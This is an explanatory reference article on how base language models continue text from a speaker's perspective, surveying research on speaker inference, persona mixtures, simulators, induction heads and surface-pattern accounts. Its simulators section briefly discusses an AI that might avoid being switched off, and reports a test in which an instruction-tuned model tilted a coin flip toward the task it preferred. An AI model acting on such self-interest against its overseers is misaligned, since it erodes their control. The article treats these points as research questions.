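# Perspective adoption by base language models trained on web-scale text

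## What a base model is and what adopting a perspective means

A base language model is a program trained only to predict how a text continues. Given the first half of a letter complaining about a landlord, it will usually produce a second half that continues the complaint. Perspective adoption is this tendency to continue a text from the viewpoint of its speaker, the person or character whose words the text presents. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models. Their developers then train them further to act as assistants, and this post-training changes how they respond to the same text. Most people have therefore never used a base model, and experience with chatbots is a poor guide to how one behaves.

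### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it.

Pretraining sets those probabilities. The training program feeds the model existing text and computes a penalty at each position, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models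 and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that, in the ideal limit, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies with which writers in the training text continued such passages. The penalty does not reward truth or agreement between documents, so the model is trained to predict the false sentences in the text as well as the true ones.

That makes the training text, or corpus, important. Many developers say little about theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the whole corpus for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, or very roughly 1,500 tokens per document. Web pages supply 76.1 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 percent and computer code 6.9 percent, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04 percent. The team started with 252.6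 billion crawled web documents, kept only those with English text, and removed spam and duplicates, which left 9.7 billion to draw from.

The document is the unit that matters for perspective. Andreas observes that web text as a whole is full of contradictions, while individual documents are mostly coherent. Some training set-ups strictly prevent the model from using one document to predict the next, even when both are in the same training sequence. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up for a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili.

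After pretraining, a user gives the model a prompt, which is the text to continue. The software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The added tokens are the continuation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. Suppose that, after a given prompt, a favourable word has probability 0.6 and a hostile word 0.4. At temperature 1, about four runs in ten produce the hostile word. At temperature 0.1, the software in effect raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales, so the hostile word appears in fewer than two runs in a hundred, even though the model is the same. A single low-temperature continuation can therefore look like a firm opinion when the model's probabilities are split. This is one reason to sample repeatedly, as Kang and colleagues do with eight continuations for every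 context.

### One prompt, two kinds of model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, and ends with the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that has been post-trained to follow instructions, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

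These are single outputs chosen as illustrations, but the difference between them is typical. The instruction-tuned model writes an answer addressed to someone. The base model continues the kind of page where the phrase might appear, and because nine words give almost no information about who is writing, its output has no discernible speaker. The University of New Mexico's online explainer *How language models are trained* (2026) gives an odder example. Prompted with an instruction to list three causes of World War I, Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral, produced the user names with ID numbers, time stamps and answer counter of a homework-help site. The explainer suggests that the passage may be a verbatim fragment of the training corpus.

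Base models can also produce chatbot-like text if the prompt looks like a chat transcript. The Understanding AI newsletter article *The many masks LLMs wear* explains how this works. A base model might continue the bare question "What's the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, because quizzes look like that. If the same question comes after the label "User" and is followed by the label "Assistant", the likely continuation is an answer. The assistant is one more speaker whose lines the model continues. Post-training then makes that speaker permanent or, in the terms of Kang and colleagues, gives the model a single "voice".

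### Perspective, style, topic and knowledge

A perspective is the set of beliefs, values, aims and knowledge from which someone writes a passage. Andreas, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, uses a similar breakdown into beliefs about how the world is, desires about how it should become, and intentions to act, including the intention to communicate something. A stance is narrower because it is a text's position on one question.

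In real text a perspective never comes alone. It comes in a certain style, on a certain topic, and it is easy to mistake one for another. An invented opening shows how they separate:

> I have kept sheep above Carrow for thirty-one years. I have lost lambs to snow, to crows and once to my brother's dog. Now a man from the ministry wants to let lynx loose in the forest and tells me I will hardly notice. Lynx hunt in packs, as anyone up here could tell him. There is a meeting on Thursday and I am going to it.

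| Possible continuation | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| "He will bring a map and a form. I will ask him who counts the lambs when two packs come down in one week." | Perspective, style, topic | Nothing |
| "I mean to shake his hand. A forest wants its hunters back, and a few lambs a year is a fair price." | Style, topic | Perspective |
| "The undersigned objects to the proposed release, since losses to lynx packs would fall upon individual holdings." | Perspective, topic | Style |
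| "It was his office that shut the school. They sent a man with a map that time too." | Perspective, style | Topic |
| "Contrary to popular belief, the lynx is a solitary animal and hunts alone." | Topic | Perspective, style |

The handshake continuation would pass most style checks, and a careless reader might take it for a good imitation of the farmer. The school continuation is in some ways the most informative. It applies the farmer's distrust of officials who do not live with the results of their decisions to a subject other than lynx, so its viewpoint cannot come from repeating what the prompt said about lynx.

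A perspective includes what the speaker knows or wrongly believes, but not the model's own ability to reproduce facts about the world. Lynx do hunt alone, and a test that scores continuations for accuracy would rank the last one in the table first because it is the only one to say so, even though it drops the farmer altogether. Andreas makes the same point with the belief that rutabagas are sentient. If a text has begun to give the best evidence for this, a plausible next phrase depends on what else a person who believes it would believe, however false and rare the belief is.

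He also gives an example in which only the character's knowledge varies. A character called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the text describes Pat as a physicist, the continuation has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the ball to land first, and the narration then corrects the mistake. The example illustrates the difference between what a character knows and what the narrator knows, but it isn't evidence about base models, because the output comes from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

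### Behaviour, representation and belief

Someone who says that a model "adopts" the farmer's perspective may be describing its behaviour, meaning that the continuation agrees with the prompt's viewpoint. Anyone can check this claim by reading enough continuations.

The claim may instead be about representation. On this reading, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, called its internal activations, encode the speaker's viewpoint in a form that a researcher could read out. Andreas argues for a deliberately limited version, in which language models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and these representations then influence what the model generates. That influence is a separate claim, since a model could encode a viewpoint without using it.

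A model's behaviour is weaker evidence of what it represents internally than it looks. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to complete. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post, but David secretly wants the post himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that generating this story requires modelling what Linda and David believe and want. That may be right, but the treacherous rival is a stock figure, and a model might also produce the story by following the pattern of similar stories, without representing David's ambition. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the model's activations or using prompts for which no stock plot exists.

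The claim about belief is that the model itself holds the viewpoint. Andreas rejects this for models trained on text by people who disagree. He argues that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to encode a belief about any given proposition, because beliefs exist only for the individual speakers being modelled. Marks and colleagues similarly call it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to characters in its text. For example, a model can use the same parameters to continue the farmer's letter and a letter from a campaigner for the return of the lynx, and a person who wrote both would not count as believing either.

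A model might still lean one way across many prompts. The University of New Mexico explainer notes that models reflect the cultural perspectives of the documents that dominate their corpora, whereas Understanding AI describes a base model as having no default personality. Studying a model's behaviour could show whether it has such a lean, but whether the lean counts as a belief depends on what one means by belief. The evidence on base models does not settle that, because it concerns behaviour and representation.

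### How clean the category "base" still is

All of this assumes that one can tell a base model from an instruction-tuned one, which has become harder. Many developers now end pretraining with a shorter stage, often called mid-training, that uses more selective text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says this stage typically mixes good general text with specialised formats such as question-and-answer pairs and instruction data (requests followed by model answers). Li and colleagues note that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included such data.

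Olmo 3 is an exception, and the quantities are published. Its mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens contains 6.1 percent instruction data and about 8.3 percent "thinking traces", worked reasoning of the kind that assistants produce before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues included both to prepare the model for post-training. They separated the messages with blank lines instead of the special markers that chat models use, so a request and its answer look like consecutive paragraphs of ordinary prose. Assistant text also had some influence on the earlier web data, because the classifier that graded pages for quality had chatbot conversations among its examples of good text.

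The instruction data is about a tenth of one percent of the almost six trillion training tokens, but small amounts late in training can matter a good deal. Li and colleagues took one half-trained model and finished training it twice, once on natural text and once on the same mix plus 7 percent instruction data. With the instruction data, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose from 43.75 to 51.21, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, more than doubled, from 12.81 to 28.89. These results show that instruction data changes how a "base" model responds to a question, but not whether it also changes the viewpoint from which the model continues a farmer's letter. Li and colleagues have released a model trained without instruction data alongside the ordinary version, so someone could test this by comparing the two. Until then, findings from recent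 base models may partly reflect assistant-like text in their training, and older base models provide safer evidence.

Researchers disagree about what produces the behaviour. One view is that the model infers from the prompt what kind of speaker is writing, narrowing down a weighted blend of possible speakers, and continues as that speaker. Another is that the model continues surface patterns of wording, and a viewpoint appears only because the people who hold it tend to use those words. A third is that a base model has a default viewpoint, learned from whatever dominates its training text, which appears when the prompt gives little information about the speaker.

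## The view that the model infers a speaker and continues as that speaker

According to the argument for this view, documents on the web often contradict one another, but each is mostly coherent because it was usually written by one person with one set of beliefs and one purpose. A model can therefore predict the second half of a document better if it uses the first half to work out what kind of person is writing. Training rewards better prediction, so it should favour models that do this.

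Andreas argues from an account of how people produce text. Beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate, which leads to words, but the corpus contains only the words. The beliefs, desires and intentions are latent variables, meaning that they shape the data without appearing in it. Andreas expects models to represent them anyway, much as models come to represent grammar without anyone labeling nouns and verbs.

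He also notes that a writer has beliefs before the first word, whereas a model starts with no commitment to any and gains information about the speaker with each new token. The model itself samples some of those tokens at random. If a letter about lynx could be either favorable or hostile and the model happens to sample a hostile word, that word becomes evidence about who is writing, and the sentences after it will tend to be hostile too.

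### The toy encyclopedia

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state, which here was a list of 512 numbers. Nothing in the training data identified the authors.

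He then had the trained network write its own articles. Of these, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author, and 36 percent only with an O-type author. This is close to the three equal shares in the corpus. If the two sets are the same size and do not overlap, a network that ignored authorship and drew every proposition from the whole encyclopedia would write a pure A article about once in a thousand attempts.

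Andreas also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. The probe identified the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy on articles outside its training set. He then set the network's initial hidden state to the average hidden state from A-type articles and generated text. The network produced A-type text 89 percent of the time and O-type text otherwise. The hidden state therefore contained information about the author, and changing it changed the network's output.

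### What an ideal reader would infer

The probe's 98 percent is hard to judge without knowing how well any reader could do. The calculation here, which is this reference's and not Andreas's, assumes that the A and B sets are the same size and share no propositions, and that each proposition is one token.

Suppose each set has $n$ propositions. An A author writes any given A proposition with probability $1/n$. An O author has twice as many to choose from, so the probability is $1/(2n)$, and a B author never writes it. The first A proposition therefore rules out B, and every A proposition doubles the odds of an A author against an O author. The three types start out equally likely, so after $k$ propositions that all come from A,

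$$P(\text{A author}) = \frac{2^k}{2^k + 1}.$$

The table also gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Each further proposition adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the log-odds, but adds less to the probability as the probability approaches 1.

| A propositions read | Probability of an A author | Log-odds | Probability that the next proposition is from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.69 | 83% |
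| 3 | 89% | 2.08 | 94% |
| 5 | 97% | 3.47 | 98% |

After five propositions, an ideal reader would always identify A and B authors correctly. The reader would mistake an O author for one of the others only if all five propositions came from the same set, which has a probability of 1/16. Averaged over the three types, the ideal reader would be right 97.9 percent of the time, so the probe did about as well as possible. The result also fits the assumption of one token per proposition. If each proposition took two or more tokens, the fifth token would come no later than the third proposition, when even an ideal reader is right at most 92 percent of the time.

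Under the same assumptions, knowing that the author is A-type halves the number of possible propositions, which lowers the prediction penalty by 0.69 per proposition. Over a whole A-type article, an ideal reader's penalty is about 5.8 lower than that of a reader that ignores authorship. On O-type articles it is about 1.1 higher, because the ideal reader initially suspects an A or B author. Averaged over all three types, the ideal reader's penalty is about 3.5 lower per article. Training to reduce the penalty therefore favors keeping track of the author, at least in a world this simple.

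### The mixture formula

Kang and colleagues apply the idea to real conversation. They write the probability of what a person says next as

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

Here $u$ is the next utterance and $c$ is the context, meaning the conversation so far. The variable $z$ is the state of the speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals, which the training data does not record. $p(z \mid c)$ is the probability of each possible speaker state given the context, and $p(u \mid c, z)$ is the probability that a speaker in that state would say $u$. The integral adds up the product of these two terms over every possible $z$.

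In the toy encyclopedia, $z$ has only three possible values. After one A proposition, the probability that the next one also comes from A is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1$ for the A author plus $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2}$ for the O author, which gives the 83 percent in the table.

The weights come from Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid c) \propto p(c \mid z)\, p(z)$. A speaker $z$ gets a large weight if they are common in the training text, likely to have written the context $c$, or both. Nearly anyone could have written a prompt such as "The president of the united states in 2006 was", so the weights stay spread over many speakers. By contrast, most of the people who could have written the sheep farmer's letter have a lot in common.

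Kang and colleagues call a well-calibrated model of this kind a persona mixture model, and they treat pretrained base models as the best current examples. They call it "binding" when the context narrows the mixture to one speaker. A life story or a few samples of someone's conversation can do this, but a short list of traits cannot, because many different people share those traits. If a prompt describes the speaker only as a 45-year-old nurse from Leeds, two continuations may give her opposite political views. On this account, this is not a mistake, because the description fits both women and each continuation is a separate sample. Kang and colleagues advise anyone who wants to keep one of the two women to add her new traits to the prompt, because the model does not store them anywhere else.

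An instruction-tuned model has a single "voice", which in the formula means that the personality part of $z$ hardly depends on the context $c$ any more. The context affects only things such as the speaker's current goal.

To apply the formula to actual base models, Kang and colleagues explicitly assume that the corpus is representative of what people write and that training has fully converged. Neither assumption holds exactly. They report that base models sometimes produce dialogue that does not belong in the conversation and may lose track of a speaker's state over long contexts. However, on most of their measures, base models imitated human speakers better than instruction-tuned models did.

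The formula follows from the law of total probability, so it holds for any probability distribution and any variable $z$, even the weather on the day of writing. Being able to write a base model's output as a mixture over speakers is therefore no evidence that the model infers speakers. For the view to be correct, the model must compute something close to $p(z \mid c)$ for speakers in particular and use it to choose the next token, and only experiments can show whether it does.

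### The same inference in in-context learning

A closely related theory came a year before Andreas's paper, from research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it for this task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of a Wikipedia biography (name, nationality, occupation). A model needs to infer this concept to predict the document, and it can make the same inference from a list of examples. Their main equation is the mixture formula with a concept in place of a speaker. The survey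 *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

Their proof shows how the weights settle on one concept. After $n$ examples, the prompt's probability under a wrong concept $\theta$ divided by its probability under the right concept $\theta^*$ is $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ stays below zero, this ratio shrinks exponentially and the wrong concept's weight in the mixture approaches zero. In the toy encyclopedia, $r_n$ is $-\ln 2$ for an O author compared with an A author, so the ratio halves with each proposition.

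Inference is harder with real prompts, because a list of opening lines from different biographies is not a natural document. The jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under every concept, and such jumps can mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept if each example provides more information about it than the jumps can obscure, so longer examples help. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the training text included the right concept.

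They tested the theory on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Each concept was a set of probabilities for moving between hidden states that emit tokens. Both LSTMs and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to infer the concept from examples in a prompt, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from a single concept, or when the training text moved between tokens at random. So the networks needed documents that differed from one another but were each internally consistent, which is the property of web text that Andreas's argument relies on.

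Xie and colleagues also found that two networks that predict new documents almost equally well can differ a good deal in how well they infer the concept behind a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, their largest transformer had a prediction loss of 1.33 and got 84.7 percent of in-context answers right. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but got 95.8 percent right. The researchers suggest that LSTMs may have an advantage because their structure resembles the process that generated the data. Reordering the four examples in a prompt also changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, although the evidence was the same.

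In a further test, the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data, and in-context learning failed again. This is a serious problem if the same is true of speakers. The farmer above Carrow is invented, so no corpus contains anything he wrote, and a model that could only choose among speakers from its training data could not continue his letter as him. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle unseen concepts by learning their parts separately and then recombining them. Hill farmers, people who distrust ministries and people who think lynx hunt in packs are all likely to appear somewhere on the web, and a model that had learned these traits separately could combine them in one man.

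A large number of possible speakers is less of an obstacle than it may seem. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a later analysis that, for one idealised class of mixtures, bounds the error above by $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components and $\tau$ is the context length. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $N$, going from a thousand components to a million only doubles the context length needed for the same bound.

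### Simulators and role-play

In *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a base model is a simulator and that the characters in its text are simulacra. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI risk had mostly argued about agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus thinks that a base model is none of these and compares it to the laws of physics, which have no goals but govern both a person trying to climb a hill and a rock rolling down it.

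Janus derives from this the prediction orthogonality thesis, that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own ability. Improving a base model should therefore make it better at continuing both the farmer's letters and those of a campaigner for the return of the lynx, without moving it towards either side. It should also get better at simulating people who reason badly.

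janus argues against thinking of the model as an actor that wants to play roles well, because such an actor would have other desires too, such as steering conversations towards text that is easy to predict or avoiding being switched off. Pretraining does not select for these desires, because it never scores the model on the consequences of text it generates. janus had seen no evidence for the additional hypothesis that there is an actor.

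Marks and colleagues later wrote a message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it avoids, and ended the text just before the result. Across 50 versions of the message, the instruction-tuned model gave a substantially higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically gave each result about 50 percent. This fits the idea of a simulator with no preferences of its own. However, the tasks came from a list of the instruction-tuned model's likes and dislikes, so the test would probably have missed any different preferences in the base model.

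In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea for dialogue, and they say that their subject is the base model. They first compare the model to an actor playing a part. But because an actor has studied one character in advance, they say the model is more like an improviser who starts with a wide range of possible characters and rules some out with each line.

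Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as an example. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model asked to think of an object does not choose one. It only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. Their example uses ChatGPT, which is instruction-tuned, but the explanation applies to any model that generates text by random sampling.

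The example is good evidence that the model did not commit to an object. It is weaker evidence that the model keeps a set of candidate objects and narrows it, since any program whose answers were consistent with the text so far would behave the same way. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, but they state flatly that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". This claim conflicts with the view that base models have a default viewpoint.

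janus considers even a distribution of speakers selected by the prompt too narrow a description. Most useful prompts never occurred in training, so the model has to work out what would follow in situations that no document describes. The prompt also grows with every token, which means that the speaker it selects can change along the way. And some tokens have little to do with anyone's beliefs or aims, such as the year in a time stamp. A story may have several characters in one scene and an implied author who wants some of them to fail. In terms of the mixture formula, $z$ would have to include the situation as well as the speaker. This is a sensible correction, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost any regularity in text counts as a fact about some situation.

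### The persona version

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, is mainly a theory of chatbots, but its first half is about pretraining. According to the theory, a model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems, and post-training then selects and refines one of them. Marks and colleagues do not claim that this idea is original, and they credit Andreas, janus and Shanahan's group, among others. They extend their argument about Linda and David to real people, such as Barack Obama giving a speech or the participants in a forum thread.

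Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona more exactly as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values must stay the same, so that persona and situation together predict what they do. Because personas are consistent, inferring them makes a speaker's text easier to predict. The idea that pretraining therefore teaches models to simulate personas is a hypothesis, as Minder and colleagues say.

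Their definition is also broader than Andreas's argument supports. His argument concerns what stays constant within one document, because that is where inference lowers the penalty. Web documents rarely have labels that link everything one person has written. A model may learn that people who distrust the ministry about lynx also distrust it about schools, but only if enough single documents contain both opinions or the model finds an indirect connection. So the argument gives good reason to expect a model to infer a speaker's stance on the subject at hand, but less reason to expect it to infer a whole persona.

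### From ideal prediction to actual models

All versions of this view reason from what an ideal predictor would do. If inferring the speaker helps prediction, then a perfect predictor makes the inference or does something equivalent. An actual model has limited training and computation, so it may do only part of this, or do it badly. Andreas says that real models do not infer the state of a writer as cleanly as his toy network did. He gives a sample that no writer with coherent beliefs would produce: the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but then recalls that her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

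He gives two reasons why the inference might fail. For decades, researchers tried to make programs discover grammar from unlabelled text, but the programs often learned the wrong structure, and a writer's beliefs are probably harder to discover than grammar. A person's full set of beliefs and goals is also far too large to fit in the few thousand tokens of context that models could use in 2022. Newer models can use much longer contexts, which weakens the second reason but not the first.

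All of Andreas's natural-language samples, good and bad, come from text-davinci-002, so like the story about Pat, they only illustrate his argument. He also reviews experiments that probe and edit the internal activations of models trained on real text. These experiments give his argument some support, but he describes what they found as narrow slices useful for particular tasks.

The toy encyclopedia avoids the problem of post-training, but its articles contain only propositions from two lists, with no style, topic or purpose. A network could do everything Andreas observed by recording only whether items from the first list, the second list or both have appeared, and roughly how many. This record could be described as a belief about the author or as a count of which strings have appeared together. Both descriptions make the same predictions in this setting, so the experiment cannot show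 whether the network inferred a speaker or learned a pattern of wording.

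## The view that the model only continues surface patterns

A program could continue the sheep farmer's letter convincingly without representing a farmer. Opponents of releasing lynx tend to write about lambs, ministries and life "up here", while supporters tend to write about habitats and apex predators. On this view, a base model has learned which words go together, and its continuation is hostile to lynx because hostile words usually follow words like those in the prompt.

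### How far words alone can go

A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how strong such cues can be. Suppose that hostile and friendly letters are equally common, and that the prompt contains four words that each appear twice as often in hostile letters. A program that treats the words as independent can simply add up the evidence:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid w_1,\dots,w_4)}{P(\text{friendly}\mid w_1,\dots,w_4)}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ln\frac{p(w_i\mid\text{hostile})}{p(w_i\mid\text{friendly})}=4\ln 2\approx 2.77$$

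The odds are 16 to 1, so the program gives a 94 percent probability that the letter is hostile. It uses only word counts, with no grammar, no facts about lynx and no information about who would lose the lambs.

Transformers trained on real text get a lot of information from which words appear earlier in the text, regardless of their order. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measures how much the earlier text still helps prediction after its words are shuffled. Shuffling all the words removed 41 percent of the usable information at medium distance from the predicted word and 84 percent at long distance. Shuffling three-word runs, with each run kept intact, removed 31 and 50 percent. Vocabulary and short phrases therefore provide much of what a model gets from a page, but a model that only counted words would miss most of what distant text contributes.

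Models also learn topic and style quickly. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) trained three base models further on abstracts of biomedical papers. The models soon gave much higher probability to biomedical topics and academic style, mostly through the first ten tokens of a text, but they learned new facts slowly. The preferences for topic and style grew largely independently of each other. Zhang and Wu did not vary stance, so stance may be harder to learn than either.

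Word associations can even affect what a model writes about an unrelated subject. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", the instruction-tuned model GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. They wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant concept, such as yellow, and compared each with a control prompt that lacked it. They measured how often the concept was closer in meaning to the test prompt's continuation than to the control's, so 50 percent means no leakage. On one measure of similarity, five base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families scored between 67 and 72 percent, and their instruction-tuned versions scored somewhat higher.

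A man's liking for yellow is hardly evidence about his job, so leakage from one to the other counts against the view that the model is reasoning about the man. The model might still be making inferences about the text, though. In a children's story, a man who likes yellow may well drive a yellow bus, and Gonen and colleagues compare the leaks to children's stories.

### How copying carries wording forward

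Association explains why a hostile word might follow other hostile words. A second mechanism, copying, explains how a particular phrase from the prompt comes back later. Transformers contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind that continues repeated sequences. Suppose that the farmer's letter contains "a man from the ministry", and that the continuation has just reached the word "man" again:

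1. While the model processes the prompt, one head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "from" now holds the information that "man" came just before.
2. At the new "man", a second head, the induction head, compares the current token with those records. It finds a match at "from" and gives that position most of its attention.
3. The induction head raises the probability of "from" as the next token. After "from", the same steps favour "the", and then "ministry".

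Induction heads follow the rule $[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$, which works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. The rule can also make predictions worse. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". A model predicts "Potter" less well there after induction heads form than before, because it gives "Dursley" a higher probability.

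Copying a prompt's words can also copy their attitude. If a prompt conveys distrust through the phrase "a man from the ministry", a continuation that repeats the phrase will sound just as distrustful, even if nothing in the model represents distrust.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also use a looser version of the rule that matches tokens that are similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found induction heads that helped to translate between English, French and German. Another head worked on lines such as "July bird: 0", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Such a head could in principle match "council" to "ministry" and bring the farmer's distrust into a passage about the village school.

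It is less clear how much of a model's use of context depends on these induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that they form abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the prediction penalty is less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Afterwards, the difference is about 0.4. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this benefit. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads form at the same time as the benefit increases. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found strong induction heads in all of them. Removing the single strongest head had a statistically significant effect on copying in three models, but only weak effects in the GPT-2 family.

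In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the importance of induction heads depends on the measure. On tasks defined by ten examples, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided that the strongest "function vector" heads stayed intact. Function vector heads encode which task the examples demonstrate, and disabling them reduced accuracy sharply. However, induction heads mattered more for how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This was true in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The farmer's letter is ordinary running text, so copying probably contributes a good deal to its continuation.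 Applying his outlook to a new subject is more like the example tasks, where copying contributed little.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a training experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one of them, the training loss excluded every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7 percent of the training text. The altered model became much worse at repeating random sequences. Yet on tasks such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China, with the answer absent from the prompt, it scored 22.1 percent on average, compared with 15.1 percent for the ordinary model. Both scores are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, but the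 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from a prompt is mostly literal copying.

Not all copying works on exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified separate heads that copy whole word meanings. When they disabled the heads that copy exact tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated. A model could therefore carry "a man from the ministry" forward as "some official", which is hard to describe as continuing a surface pattern.

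### The argument from form and meaning

A philosophical argument also supports the view. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, but the training text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on text alone cannot learn the relation, however much text there is.

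Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus knows no English, but it taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Bender and Koller accept that it might pass for B in small talk, which only has to be internally coherent. If A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. But if a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. GPT-2, a base model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

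GPT-2's answer is weak evidence about larger models, but Bender and Koller's argument does not depend on model size. One objection is that enough text might make up for the missing intents. They reply that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. This reply is weaker than the rest of their argument, because a model that learns parts and recombines them does not need to memorise every pair.

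The argument also has limited bearing on perspective adoption. It counts against the claim that a model shares the farmer's intentions, but not against the claim that it infers what kind of person is writing. To continue the farmer's letter, a model must learn which beliefs, complaints and plans tend to occur together in one person's writing. That is a relation between pieces of text, and the network in Andreas's toy encyclopedia learned a simple version of it from text alone. Bender and Koller could accept this and still deny that the network knew what any of its propositions meant. Their octopus adopts B's perspective in small talk, at least in its behaviour.

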